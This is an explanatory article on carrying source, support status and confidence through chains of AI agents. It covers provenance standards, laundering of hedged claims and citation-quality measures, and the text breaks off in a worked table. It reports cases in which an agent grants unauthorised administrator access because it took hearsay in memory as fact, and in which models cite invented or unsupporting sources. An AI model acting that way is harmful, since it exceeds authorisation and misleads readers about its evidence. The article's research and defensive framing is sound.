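# Carrying Provenance and Confidence Through Chains of AI Agents

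## What does it mean for a claim to carry its source and its confidence?

The provenance of a claim is the record of where it came from and what happened to it on the way. Its confidence is the stated or measured probability that it is true. Human authors convey both with footnotes and with wording such as "according to a pilot study", "may" and "reportedly". AI systems that divide work among several programs need to pass the same information from one program to the next, but they can easily pass on the claim alone.

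### Agents, chains and hand-offs

An agent is a language model, with instructions and tools, that does one part of a task. The tools might be a web search, a database or a store of notes. When one agent's output becomes another's input, the agents form a chain, which may run in a line or branch like a tree. Often one agent, the orchestrator, assigns parts of the work to subagents and combines their results. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for recording what agents do, lists the things that can shape a single result: retrieved documents, tool outputs, memory items, messages from other agents and intermediate claims.

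A hand-off is the point where one agent's output passes to another agent, a memory or a reader. The recipient usually has only that output. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) built a very simple chain of five agents. Each agent was a fresh call to a model, with no memory of earlier calls, and wrote a summary for the next. In the plain-text version, the fifth agent cannot see what the first one read. If the word "may" is missing from the fourth summary, the fifth agent cannot know it was ever there.

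Many chains start with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a collection for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input. The model then writes its answer from those passages, often with citations, which encourage readers to trust it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Relevant Is Not Warranted* that citations reduce a hard verification problem to a visible cue that a sentence has a source, even though the source may be too weak, narrow or old to support it.

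In a hypothetical case, a pilot study tests an additive in 24 battery cells and finds that it may slow capacity loss, the gradual decline in how much charge a cell can hold. Four hand-offs later, an agent states as fact that the additive slows capacity loss.

| Stage | Sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot study | "In this pilot study of 24 cells, the additive may slow capacity loss." | |
| Reading agent's note | "Pilot study, 24 cells: additive may slow capacity loss." | Shorter, nothing of substance missing |
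| Summariser | "A study found that the additive slows capacity loss." | "Pilot", "24 cells" and "may" are gone |
| Memory | "The additive slows capacity loss." | The study is gone |
| Report writer | "Research shows that the additive slows capacity loss." | A bare assertion now appears to have research behind it |

Each edit is ordinary. The summariser's job was to shorten, and it cut words that were not the topic of the sentence. No agent invented an experiment, and the additive may well work. But an engineer who reads the report cannot tell that all the evidence comes from 24 cells.

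*FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) describes a case where the harm is more immediate. An agent hears that "someone said Alice was promoted this morning". The memory system stores a dated statement that Alice now has administrator status, and a later step reads the entry and grants Alice access that nobody had authorised. Kwon argues that the fact survived and lost only its status as hearsay. The fact changed too, from a promotion to administrator rights, but keeping "someone said" would have prompted a check.

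### Four things that can go missing

A claim can lose its source, lineage, support status or confidence while keeping the other three.

The source of the battery claim is the pilot study. Its lineage is the path from the study through the note, the summary and the memory entry to the report. If the report writer had cited the study by name, the engineer could open it and find the "may", but could not tell which agent dropped the word or whether the report's other claims went through the same summariser.

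Lineage also matters when a claim seems to have many sources. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) describes an agent that gives 1204 as the founding date of the fictional Veramoor and calls the date widely documented. Every page the agent retrieved contains that date, but the pages cite one another back to a single anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing. A list of the pages would look like strong evidence unless it also showed how they cite one another.

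Support status is a label for whether the evidence supports a claim, contradicts it or leaves it unverified. The label applies to a particular wording of the claim. The pilot study supports "the additive may slow capacity loss" but leaves "the additive slows capacity loss" unverified. If the summariser drops "may" from the reading agent's note, the "supported" label becomes wrong, even if every agent copies the label accurately.

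Confidence is a matter of degree, and a hedge such as "may" expresses it roughly. A claim can be passed along with a confidence number but without the information a reader would need to check that number. For example, "The additive slows capacity loss (60% likely)" gives a confidence but no source. The number is informative only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 60% of claims with that label turn out to be true.

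Designers keep different parts of this information. The fuller version of the chain in Cao and Dou's experiment passes along each claim with its support status, source, evidence and transmission history, but no probability. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, proposes a record for agent memory with four fields: the claim, its source, its certainty ("asserted", "hedged", "rumor" or "unverified") and the date at which it held. The date is useful because a claim can become outdated even if its source and certainty are preserved. The record has no field for the steps between the source and the memory.

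### Whose doubt?

"Confidence" is ambiguous in a chain because the same sentence can carry at least three kinds of doubt. The researchers doubt their own finding, which is why they wrote "may". The reading agent may doubt that it read the study correctly, perhaps because the scan was poor and "24" could be a count of cells or of battery packs. The agent may also doubt that the claim is true, whatever the researchers thought, because it has seen other small trials of additives come to nothing.

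An agent can be confident that it read a claim correctly but doubt that the claim is true. Suppose it puts 95% on having correctly read a sentence about a battery additive and 40% on the additive working. If its note has only one field, "confidence: 0.95", the next agent can take that as a 95% chance that the additive works, because the field doesn't indicate what the number measures.

Work outside the study of agents has long kept some of these apart. *Uncertainty Management in the Construction of Knowledge Graphs* (2024), a survey on building databases of linked facts from text, distinguishes uncertainty in the source data from uncertainty introduced by the extraction algorithm. *Annotating Scientific Uncertainty* (2025) presents a tool that finds expressions of doubt in research papers and marks whether the doubt is the paper's authors' own or comes from earlier work they cite. In Kwon's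 record, the certainty field is defined as the standing of the source and excludes the model's opinion.

Keeping these doubts separate matters because each calls for a different response. An agent that suspects a misreading should reread the paper, but rereading can't resolve the doubt reported in the paper, which only more cells can resolve. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to argue against relying on a single score, which can show that an output is risky but often not why, or whether the next agent should retry, verify or ask for clarification. The argument has less force against a record with a separate field for each doubt, although agents would then have to fill in and read more fields.

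### Influence, support and truth

Wang and colleagues, in their survey of agent traces, distinguish influence from support. One item influences another if the second would have been different without the first. An item supports a claim if its content gives grounds for the claim. In their example, a false memory item can cause an action without supporting any claim. A full log of a chain can blur the two relations, so it does not by itself prove the chain's conclusions.

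Influence and support are tested differently. We can test whether the memory entry influenced the battery report by deleting the entry, running the chain again and seeing whether the sentence disappears. We can test whether the pilot study supports the sentence by comparing the two texts, regardless of the history of the run. In the battery case, the memory entry influenced the report but is not evidence about batteries, since it is only a copy of a copy. A source can also support a sentence without having influenced it. For example, the report writer might produce the sentence from memory, then find and cite a paper that supports it.

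A log can show that the report writer opened the memory entry, but inferring that the entry changed the report requires a rerun or comparable test. Citations are weaker evidence of influence than logs. Wang and colleagues class a citation generated by the agent as a self-report, because a model can cite a passage it did not use, and the passage may not support the claim.

A claim can keep its source and confidence and still be false. Even if every agent had preserved the "may", the 24 cells and the name of the study, the claim could be wrong because the instrument that measured the cells was faulty. The bare memory entry, which has lost all these details, is true if the additive works. In their test of citations, Wang and colleagues told annotators to ignore whether a claim is true and to judge only what wording the cited passage supports. Cao and Dou likewise caution that an agent that passes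 on an unsupported claim unchanged has not made it supported, and that one that contradicts it has not necessarily introduced a falsehood. A record helps the reader decide how far to rely on a claim and where to check it if it matters.

### Languages that mark how the speaker knows

English speakers can choose whether to say how they know something and how sure they are. "The additive slows capacity loss" is a complete sentence whether the speaker ran the experiment, read about it or heard a rumour. Many other languages have evidentials, which are grammatical markers of how the speaker came to know something, and some of these languages require them. *Speaking about knowledge* (Aikhenvald, 2023) reports that linguists have described evidentials in more than a quarter of the world's languages. Tariana, an Arawak language of northern Brazil, has five, which mark whether the speaker saw something,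 perceived it by another sense, inferred it from visible traces, assumed it by reasoning or heard it from someone else.

De Haan's *Semantic Distinctions of Evidentiality* uses a looser count and reports a higher figure, with grammatical evidentials in 237 of 418 languages. These include some, such as Dutch, where an auxiliary verb can mark the source of a claim. English is among the 181 without any, since "reportedly" is an ordinary adverb.

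Evidentials mark how a speaker got a piece of information. Both linguists distinguish them from markers of certainty, and Aikhenvald notes that they have no direct connection with truth, since a speaker can lie by choosing the wrong one. Some evidential systems record something close to lineage. Mamaindê, another language of Brazil, distinguishes second-hand from third-hand reports. In the battery chain, the reading agent would use the second-hand form and the summariser the third-hand form. Jiao and colleagues draw a similar distinction for agents. They call a report "testimony" if it comes from a source that established the fact directly, and "hearsay" if it passed through someone who did not. They point out that "X told me" fits both, so an agent has to know where X got the information before it can classify the report.

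Kwon takes a design lesson from these languages. A program that shortens text can delete an optional word such as "reportedly" and leave a grammatical sentence, but an obligatory slot is harder to drop unnoticed. Labelled fields would give a memory system something like that slot. Unlike grammar, which binds every speaker of a language, these fields would bind only the agents whose instructions or software enforce them.

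### Laundering

Laundering is any step that makes a claim look better supported than its evidence warrants, without adding new evidence. The summariser did this in the battery chain by dropping the "may". The edit would have been a legitimate update if the summariser had made it because of a newly found trial with thousands of cells. Laundering does not require deception. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) reports that hearsay in an agent's memory can come to be treated as settled fact without any attacker.

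The word is recent in this field, and authors combine it with other words to name different losses. Kwon calls a rewrite "factwashing" if it keeps the claim but removes who made it, how sure they were or when it held. The resulting memory may be impossible to correct because its basis is gone, falsely confident because its hedge is gone, or both, as with the battery entry.

Shi and colleagues use the term "confidence laundering" for what happens when one agent passes an uncertain decision to another in a tidy form that hides the uncertainty. An agent can output exactly the same text whether it barely favored an answer or was certain of it, so the receiving agent cannot tell the difference. Structured formats add to the effect because a value in a data field looks validated merely by being there.

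Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, locate the problem at interfaces that a system trusts. Suppose the report writer sends the battery sentence to a "fact-checking tool" that is itself a language model with no access to the study, and the tool answers "correct". Many systems would record that answer as a tool result, just like a database reading, and change the claim's status from unverified to verified. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that this confuses how information arrived with why anyone should believe it. Their argument is theoretical and sets a strict standard, under which only new observations or externally validated rules can strengthen a claim. By that standard, a second model's judgement cannot strengthen the claim even if the model has a good record of catching errors, though a reader may reasonably give such a record some weight. Even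 without the strict standard, the tool's answer deserves only the trust that the model behind it has earned, because a tool call does not make the answer more reliable.

"Citation laundering" has two meanings. Wang and colleagues use it for citing a real and relevant source in support of a claim stronger than the source allows. In one of their cases, a passage suggests that men may have been more susceptible to a historical plague, and an answer cites it for the unqualified claim that they were. Jiao and colleagues use the term for the error in the Veramoor case, where several pages derive from one weak origin and an agent counts them as independent confirmation. They call this "source-dependence citation laundering" to distinguish it from the first meaning. Comparing a cited page with the sentence that cites it can expose the plague error but not the Veramoor error, because each Veramoor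 page does give the date as 1204.

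## What do provenance standards record?

If every agent in the battery chain had kept a record of what it read and wrote, the engineer could trace the report's sentence back to the 24 cells. The most general standard format for such records is PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013. PROV consists of twelve documents, four of them full W3C standards, according to Dublin Core's *PROV*, an entry in a directory of metadata standards. Its core is the data model in W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013).

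### Entities, activities and agents

A PROV record is a graph with three kinds of node. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's actions. People, organisations and running software can all be agents, so the research team and the summariser in the battery chain both qualify.

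The links have names in the past tense because they describe what happened. An activity "used" an entity, and a new entity "was generated by" an activity. An entity "was derived from" an earlier entity and "was attributed to" an agent. An activity "was associated with" the agent responsible for it, and it "was informed by" another activity if it used an entity the other generated. An agent can have "acted on behalf of" another, as a subagent does for an orchestrator.

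Recording derivation requires more than a log of inputs and outputs. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The activity used the paint and generated the painting, but the painting would not normally count as derived from that paint. The standard sets no test for derivation, so whoever writes the record has to decide. This problem is common with language models. If a summariser receives twelve notes and writes one sentence, software can log that the summariser used all twelve, but a person or program still has to work out which notes the sentence came from.

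### The battery chain as a PROV graph

The battery chain has five entities, each with an activity that generated it and an agent responsible for that activity.

| Entity | Generated by | Which used | Associated agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot study | Testing and writing up | Measurements of 24 cells | Research team |
| Note | Reading | Pilot study | Reading agent |
| Summary | Summarising | Note | Summariser |
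| Memory entry | Storing | Summary | Memory agent |
| Report sentence | Writing | Memory entry | Report writer |

Each entity from the note down was derived from the one in the row above it, so four derivation links lead from the report sentence back to the study. In PROV's own notation, the summariser's step looks like this:

```
entity(note, [prov:value="Pilot study, 24 cells: additive may slow capacity loss."])
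entity(summary, [prov:value="A study found that the additive slows capacity loss."])
activity(summarising)
agent(summariser, [prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent'])
used(summarising, note)
wasGeneratedBy(summary, summarising)
wasAssociatedWith(summarising, summariser)
wasDerivedFrom(summary, note)
```

The optional attribute `prov:value` holds the wording, so the engineer can follow the derivation links and see that "may" disappeared between the note and the summary. If the attribute is omitted, the graph has the same shape, but she would have to find the texts elsewhere.

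Every line of this record is true, but none shows that the summary makes a stronger claim than the note. The `wasDerivedFrom` link applies to faithful and distorted summaries alike. PROV also has three narrower kinds of derivation: revision, quotation and primary source. A "primary source" link from the report sentence straight to the pilot study would save the engineer some steps, but it would not show whether the study supports the sentence. W3C also acknowledges that what counts as a primary source can be a matter of interpretation.

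PROV can also describe where a provenance record came from. It lets an author group statements into a named "bundle". A bundle is an entity, so it can have its own author and date. If the summariser wrote the lines above about its own work, a bundle can show that, and the engineer may trust them less than lines that the software running the chain wrote automatically. When a program merges several bundles, it can record the result as a new bundle derived from the old ones.

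### Confidence is left to extensions

PROV reserves five attribute names (label, location, role, type and value), none of which expresses confidence or support status. A designer can add a custom attribute such as `ex:confidence=0.4`, but W3C assigns no meaning to attributes outside its own vocabulary. Another program can copy the number accurately but can't determine whether it is a probability, a quality score or the model's rating of its own reading.

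An extension could still use PROV's structure well, because PROV allows attributes on most links as well as on entities. In the earlier example, a designer could put the 95% confidence that the study was read correctly on the derivation link between the study and the note, and the 40% confidence that the additive works on an entity representing the claim. That would avoid the ambiguity of a single confidence field, at least among programs that share the extension. An entity's attributes in PROV are meant to stay fixed for a while, so if a larger trial raised the 40% to 70%, the tidy way to record the change would be to create a new version of the claim and link it to the old one.

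### Adding prompts and model calls

Plain PROV records a prompt as an entity, the same type it uses for a photograph. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV with types for the work of AI agents. An AI agent is a kind of PROV agent, and each tool run or model call is an activity. A model call uses a prompt and generates a response, which the graph attributes to the agent. The call also links to a description of the model, including its name, provider and temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. A "was informed by" link connects a tool run to any model call it relied on. The same graph includes ordinary steps such as simulations, so a user can trace a prompt's effects through the rest of the work and back to the prompt.

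They built this into Flowcept, an open-source system for recording scientific workflows. A developer adds one line of code above a tool's function and wraps the model in a recorder that captures the prompt, the response and the model's details. The test case was a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. For each layer of metal, a physics model predicts the results of several control options and an analysis program scores them. An agent running GPT-4o then picks one option, and its choice informs the choice for the next layer, so one bad decision can affect many later layers. A researcher can use the graph to trace a faulty result back to the prompts, scores and decisions behind it. Souza and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary. The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development, and the first implementation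 stored only an ID and a name for each agent.

In the battery chain, PROV-AGENT would preserve the summariser's instructions. If the prompt had asked for "one short, clear sentence", the engineer would have a likely explanation for the missing "may". However, PROV-AGENT treats each response as one object, so the graph does not show which sentences in a response came from the study and which the model supplied from its training.

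### Nanopublications, execution traces and signed files

A nanopublication is a small machine-readable package that records a single claim. It is used mostly in the life sciences and has three parts: an assertion, the provenance of that assertion, and information about who published the package and when. For the battery finding, the assertion would link the additive to slower capacity loss, the provenance would point to the pilot study, and the publication information would name the reading agent. This separates the researchers who made the finding from the agent that encoded it.

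The nanopublication format does not require a confidence value. Assertions usually consist of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "additive – slows – capacity loss", which leaves no obvious place for the word "may". An author who wants to keep it must choose a weaker relation or add a statement about certainty. Nanopublications also do not record what happens to the claim afterwards. If another agent writes a sentence based on one, the sentence stays linked to it only if that agent keeps the nanopublication's identifier.

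OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, records how the chain runs. Each span records one timed operation, such as a model call or a database query. Spans from one job form a trace, and each span can point to the operation that started it. A trace of the battery chain could show that the summariser ran after the reading agent, called a particular model and finished in two seconds. This helps developers diagnose slow or failed steps. The nesting of spans shows which operation called which, but text can also pass between operations that never called each other. Developers can attach prompts, outputs and scores to a span as attributes, but the basic format does not define a relation for one text deriving from or supporting another.

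C2PA, a standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is meant to address forgery, which is not the main concern of either format above. It attaches a signed record, called a Content Credential, to a file such as a photograph, a video or a PDF. The record can list the tools that created or edited the file and the earlier files that went into it. It also contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the content. A reader can use the signature and the fingerprint to check who signed the record and whether anyone has altered the file since.

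A valid signature shows who signed a file and that its content has not changed since, but not whether the content is true. If the report writer's organisation signed a PDF containing the battery sentence, the credential would be valid even if the sentence were false. The credential also covers the file as a whole, so a sentence that an agent copies from the PDF into its notes is no longer signed. Software that strips a file's metadata can also remove the credential.

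### What agent protocols carry

Agents often exchange work through shared protocols, so a standard field in a protocol message would reach many systems. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. In both its November 2025 version (Model Context Protocol, 2025) and the draft schema that preceded its July 2026 release, a piece of content can carry three annotations: `audience`, `priority` and `lastModified`. None of them records support status or confidence.

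The closest thing to a source field is the address of a resource, which identifies a file or page but not the passage an agent relied on. The `priority` annotation is a number from 0 to 1 that could be mistaken for a probability, but it measures importance, and a value of 1 means that the data is effectively required. The `lastModified` annotation gives the date the resource last changed, but a recently edited file can still contain outdated claims. MCP also has "tool annotations", but the Model Context Protocol blog presents them as a way for servers to describe how their tools behave.

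Developers can add the missing information in a message's optional `_meta` field or in the structured data that a tool returns. The July 2026 release of the Model Context Protocol (2026) allows that structured data to be any JSON value. A tool could therefore return Kwon's four-field record, including a claim's source and certainty. The next agent would benefit only if its developer had agreed on the field names or had told the model to look for them.

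The same release of the Model Context Protocol (2026) did standardise some metadata. Every request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities in `_meta`, and clients should also identify themselves. This helps to show which program made a request, but not where a claim in the reply came from. The release also accidentally dropped the optional `_meta` field from five message types, and the protocol's changelog lists its restoration as a later change. Until then, any provenance that a developer had stored there would have had no place in the schema.

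The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, covers messages between agents rather than calls to tools. In version 0.3, from July 2025, a message consists of parts containing text, files or structured data, and an agent returns finished work as an "artifact". Messages, parts and artifacts accept free-form metadata, and developers can define extensions. That version has no standard field for a claim's source, support status or confidence, so two organisations connecting their agents would have to agree on such fields themselves.

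### Nine relations in one graph

The standards above record production, timing or authorship, and citations record what a writer offers as evidence. In their survey of agent traces, Wang and colleagues try to combine these. They define execution provenance as a graph of a single run, G = (V, E, τ, λ, α), where V is the set of nodes and E is the set of links. A node is an item with content (such as a document or claim), a step (such as a model call), or an actor that carried out a step. Two nodes can have several links between them. The function τ gives each node a type, λ gives each link a relation, and α attaches details such as times, content and trust labels.

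The survey defines nine relations. The software that runs the agent can log some of them. Others have to be inferred afterwards by a person, a model or a test, or declared by the agent itself.

| Relation | When it holds | Example in the battery chain | How it gets recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | The software gave an item to a step | The summariser's model call received the note | Logged |
| Generate | A step produced an item | The call produced the summary | Logged |
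| Update | A new version replaced the old one in the same place | A corrected entry overwrites the memory entry | Logged or inferred |
| Trigger | Something caused a step to happen at all | An empty memory search sets off a web search | Logged or inferred |
| Depend-on | A step would have run differently without an item or an earlier step | The report writer searches for the additive by the name used in the memory entry | Inferred |
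| Derive | One item's content is a transformation of another's | The memory entry shortens the summary | Inferred or declared |
| Support | One item gives sufficient grounds for a claim or a step | The study supports "the additive may slow capacity loss" | Inferred or declared |
| Contradict | Two items cannot both be true | Two memory entries give opposite results for the same test | Inferred or declared |
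| Invalidate | Later evidence of at least equal authority makes an item unusable as grounds | A much larger trial finds no effect, so the memory entry stays on file but agents may no longer rely on it | Inferred or declared |

Use, Generate and Derive come from PROV unchanged. Update, Trigger, Depend-on and Invalidate are stricter or more specific versions of PROV relations. For example, PROV's invalidation marks the end of an entity, whereas the survey's version keeps the entity on record and marks it as unreliable. Only Support and Contradict have no counterpart in PROV, because they require someone to compare the content of two items.

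Wang and colleagues define evidence tracing as a projection, a procedure that produces a simpler graph from this one. The projection keeps the Support, Contradict, Invalidate and Derive links and discards the other five kinds. It then adds a "support-candidate" link between an item and a claim if content could have flowed from the item to the claim through the logged steps and nobody has yet recorded a Support or Invalidate link between them. In their worked example, the projection keeps seven of the twenty links and adds four candidates.

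If software logged every step of the battery chain but nobody judged whether any text supported another, the projection would add a candidate link from the pilot study to the report sentence. That link would mean only that the study's content could have reached the sentence. A reviewer would still have to read both and decide whether a study of 24 cells that says "may" justifies the report's "slows".

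The simpler graph leaves out which actor carried out each step, so the engineer could see that "may" disappeared between the note and the summary but not which agent wrote the summary. Two runs can also produce the same simpler graph even if they used different agents and tools and did the work in a different order. The engineer would use the simpler graph to find the unsupported sentence and the full graph to find the faulty step.

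### Why a complete log does not show that a claim is supported

Two runs of the battery chain could have the same steps, models and timings, but the summariser could write "may slow" in one and "slows" in the other. Both logs would have the same pattern of Use and Generate links. If the logs also contain the full texts, they hold everything a reviewer needs to judge whether the claim is supported, but the reviewer still has to make that judgement.

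More detailed logging does not remove this step. Wang and colleagues consider a designer who wants an auditor to be able to reconstruct why an agent acted. They argue that ordinary step-by-step logs already capture Use and Generate, and that finer logs, even of individual tokens (the fragments of words that models process), would not reveal Depend-on or Support. Establishing Depend-on requires a rerun or tracking how information flows through the chain, while establishing Support requires reviewers with a shared rule for how much evidence is enough. The designer should therefore spend money on the ability to replay runs and on a protocol for reviewers rather than on finer logs. That seems right for Support, although finer logs may still help with other problems, such as finding where a run failed.

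The rule for how much support is "enough" has to come from outside the graph. The survey defines a source as supporting a claim if taking the source as given raises the grounds for the claim above a threshold set in advance. A hobbyist choosing a battery might accept a 24-cell pilot study as enough support for "the additive slows capacity loss", but an engineer designing a car would not. If the reviewers do not state their threshold, a second team may label the same pair of texts differently even if neither team made a mistake.

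Some steps can be fully checked from a log. If a program copied a sentence exactly or converted minutes into hours, anyone can repeat the operation and confirm the output, and software can use this by calculating results directly from recorded sources. But this only shows that the output follows from the input, which may be wrong. Most hand-offs between language models can't be fully checked this way, because summarising and rewording have no single correct output.

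A chain can also log a check, such as a second model's verdict that the study supports the sentence. The entry proves only that the check took place and what the verdict was, as with the "fact-checking tool" in Romanchuk and Bondar's argument. Wang and colleagues would keep this verdict separate from the report writer's own citation for that sentence. Both are Support links, but the checker inferred the first, while the agent under review declared the second. If the graph merged them, nobody could search for citations that the checker had rejected.

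### Three gaps, and the limits of the survey

Wang and colleagues apply this framework to 71 works and identify three gaps. The first is that few of the systems they reviewed combine detailed provenance with several of the six purposes it can serve, which are verifying claims, attributing them, debugging, enforcing safety rules, auditing and recovering from errors. Tools that check claims mostly examine retrieved documents and final answers, while tools that control what an agent may do often don't check whether the evidence supports its claims. The survey's table lists only each system's main purpose, so it supports a finding of limited integration but doesn't rule out that some systems do more.

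Second, they found that none of the 25 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems) in their catalogue covers the whole provenance chain. A test of the whole chain would have to follow evidence and tool outputs through memory updates and intermediate claims to the final answer, any changes the agent made to outside systems, and any repairs. The existing benchmarks cover parts of this. Those for retrieval-augmented generation label which evidence supports an answer but do not release records of tool calls or memory. Neither of the two memory benchmarks tests where a stored item came from.

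A full benchmark would be hard to score because reviewers can reasonably disagree about whether a passage that was present but unnecessary counts as a dependency. The same run may therefore have several defensible graphs, and scoring a system against just one of them would partly measure agreement with the person who drew it. Wang and colleagues suggest accepting any graph from an agreed set, scoring each link by how many reviewers marked it, or looking for the smallest graph that explains the output when someone replays the run. They leave open which the field should adopt. Dependency links are easier to test, with one rerun for each suspected link.

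The remaining gap is protection against tampering. None of the reviewed descriptions of systems for monitoring agents or recording provenance mentions signed traces or another way to detect later changes, so an outside auditor has to trust whoever holds the log. C2PA shows that signing a history is technically feasible for files. Similar methods could reveal edits made to an agent's log after it was signed, but not entries that were already false at signing.

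These findings apply to a selected set of 71 works. The reviewers started from fifteen, including PROV-DM and OpenTelemetry, and followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new that met their criteria. They did not search publication databases by keyword, and none of the fifteen starting works is a standard for signing content. The full set contains 51 peer-reviewed papers, 17 preprints and 3 standards or specifications. No independent second reviewer classified the works, so we don't know how often another team would have classified them the same way. Wang and colleagues accept that a system's absence from their tables is not evidence that it does not exist. A benchmark covering the whole chain could exist outside their set, particularly in a field where 24 of the 71 works date from 2026.

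## What does a citation in a retrieval-augmented answer prove?

A citation in a generated answer links a sentence to a source. In the graph described above, it is a declared Support link, which means the system that wrote the answer offers the source as evidence and nobody else has checked the link yet. How much a reader can conclude from the citation depends on how the system attached it and which checks it would pass.

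### Three ways to attach a citation

The simplest way to produce citations is to have the model cite as it writes. The software gives the model numbered passages from the retrieval step and instructs it to put the number of the supporting passage after each sentence. The model generates these numbers the same way it generates words, so it can leave one out, pick the wrong one, or cite a passage that is on the same topic but doesn't support the sentence. If it writes web addresses instead of numbers, it can invent one.

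Alternatively, a second pass can add citations to a finished answer. A search program compares each sentence with a collection of documents and cites the closest match. It nearly always finds something to cite, but the match may be poor. Even a close match can differ in an important way. For example, "The additive slows capacity loss" would match the battery pilot study very well, even though it omits the study's "may".

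*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) tested both methods on 1,000 factual questions. When ChatGPT answered from five retrieved passages and cited them as it wrote, the cited passages fully supported 73.6% of its sentences on average. When it answered from memory and a search program added the citations, the figure was 26.7%, although the answers were almost as accurate. Many of the sentences written from memory were correct but did not resemble any retrieved passage. However, the two methods differed both in how citations were added and in whether the model saw the passages.

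Citing afterwards can do better than citing while writing if the second pass also looks for evidence and verifies it. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods, nearly all built on the small model Llama-3.1-8B. On the questions from Gao and colleagues' benchmark, the most elaborate method of citing afterwards found 75% of the expected sources, against 37% for its counterpart that cited while writing, and its citations were more often correct. On a fact-checking dataset, citing while writing scored 94% for correctness but covered only 27% of the expected sources, while citing afterwards scored about 75% on both. These scores can't follow the paper's definitions exactly, because correctness as defined there includes a recall term almost the same as coverage, and such low coverage would bring the 94% far down. The direction of the trade-off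 is therefore more informative than the values. Human raters found citations that were invented or outside the dataset's reference list in 41% of the answers with citations written along the way and 37% of those with citations added later.

A system can also return exact words from the source, so that the reader can check a claim without opening the document. The quotation is guaranteed to be accurate if software copies it directly from the stored text, but if the model generates it, someone has to check it against the source.

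*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that typed their own quotations. The models answered 222 questions about four clinical guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and had to follow every claim with a word-for-word quotation from the guideline. Software searched for each quotation in the section it supposedly came from. A language model then judged whether the quotations alone fully supported the claim.

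| Model | Claims with an accurate quotation | Claims that the quotations fully supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% |

Copying was a problem mainly for three small models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, for which only 69.0% of quotations passed the software check. The larger models copied well but often quoted too little. When Zhang and colleagues searched the sections that Claude Opus 5 had read for better quotations, the share of its claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. So for most of the claims that had lacked full support, the guideline contained the evidence but the quotation left part of it out.

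An accurate quotation can also mislead by omission. The software check in this test accepted an ellipsis in the middle of a quotation, and the judge saw only the quotation. A model that quoted the pilot study as "the additive … slow capacity loss" could therefore have passed both stages. Quoting a passage without its context can also mislead. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, sampled verbatim snippets from two research systems and found that about 4% of the snippets from one and 6% from the other lacked context, which changed or obscured their meaning.

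Most research deals with coarser citations than these. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers, of which 43% deal with citations to whole documents, 40% with citations to paragraphs, and only 12% with citations to single sentences. A citation to a whole document leaves the reader to find the relevant passage, which in a clinical guideline could take longer than reading the answer.

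### Attribution to identified sources

To measure citations, researchers needed a rule for when a source backs a sentence. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed one, called "attributable to identified sources" (AIS), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. Let P be the parts of a collection that the system points to. A statement s made at time t is attributable to P if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s".

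The test applies to what a sentence means in context. Suppose a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". The reply alone doesn't identify a person or a date, so the annotator first has to work out the full statement, that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. The sentence passes if the source gives his birth date as February 1943 and the release date as November 1968, even if the number 25 appears nowhere in it. If an annotator can't work out what a sentence means, it fails before anyone looks at the source.

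AIS does not measure whether a source is true or good, and Rashkin and colleagues leave source quality to other measures. "According to an anonymous forum post, Veramoor was founded in 1204" passes if the post gives that date. Several other pages that support the date may all have taken it from that post.

The "chosen level of confidence" works like the threshold for support in the survey of agent traces. A strict level would rule out "According to the pilot study, the additive slows capacity loss", which many people would accept in conversation even though the researchers claimed less.

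### Citation recall and precision

Human annotators are slow and expensive, so Gao and colleagues automated the judgement in a benchmark called ALCE. It uses a natural language inference model, which classifies whether one text entails another. The function φ(A, s) equals 1 if the model classifies text A as entailing sentence s, and 0 otherwise. C is the set of passages that s cites.

A sentence has a citation recall of 1 if it has at least one citation and φ(C, s) = 1 with all the cited passages joined together. Otherwise, its recall is 0. The recall of an answer is the average over its sentences.

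Citation precision is a score for each citation c of a sentence s. The citation is irrelevant if it does not support the sentence alone, φ(c, s) = 0, and the other citations support the sentence without it, φ(C without c, s) = 1. The precision of c is 1 if the sentence has a recall of 1 and c is not irrelevant. Redundant citations are allowed if each supports the sentence alone, because human authors often cite several sources for an important claim.

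Suppose an agent receives these three passages about the battery additive:

- P1: "In this pilot study of 24 cells, the additive may slow capacity loss."
- P2: "Each cell in the pilot study went through 500 charging cycles."
- P3: "The additive is a lithium salt that dissolves in the cell's liquid."

It writes four sentences with five citations.

| Sentence | Citations | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
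| "The pilot study put 24 cells through 500 charging cycles each." | P1, P2 | 1 | P1: 1, P2: 1 |
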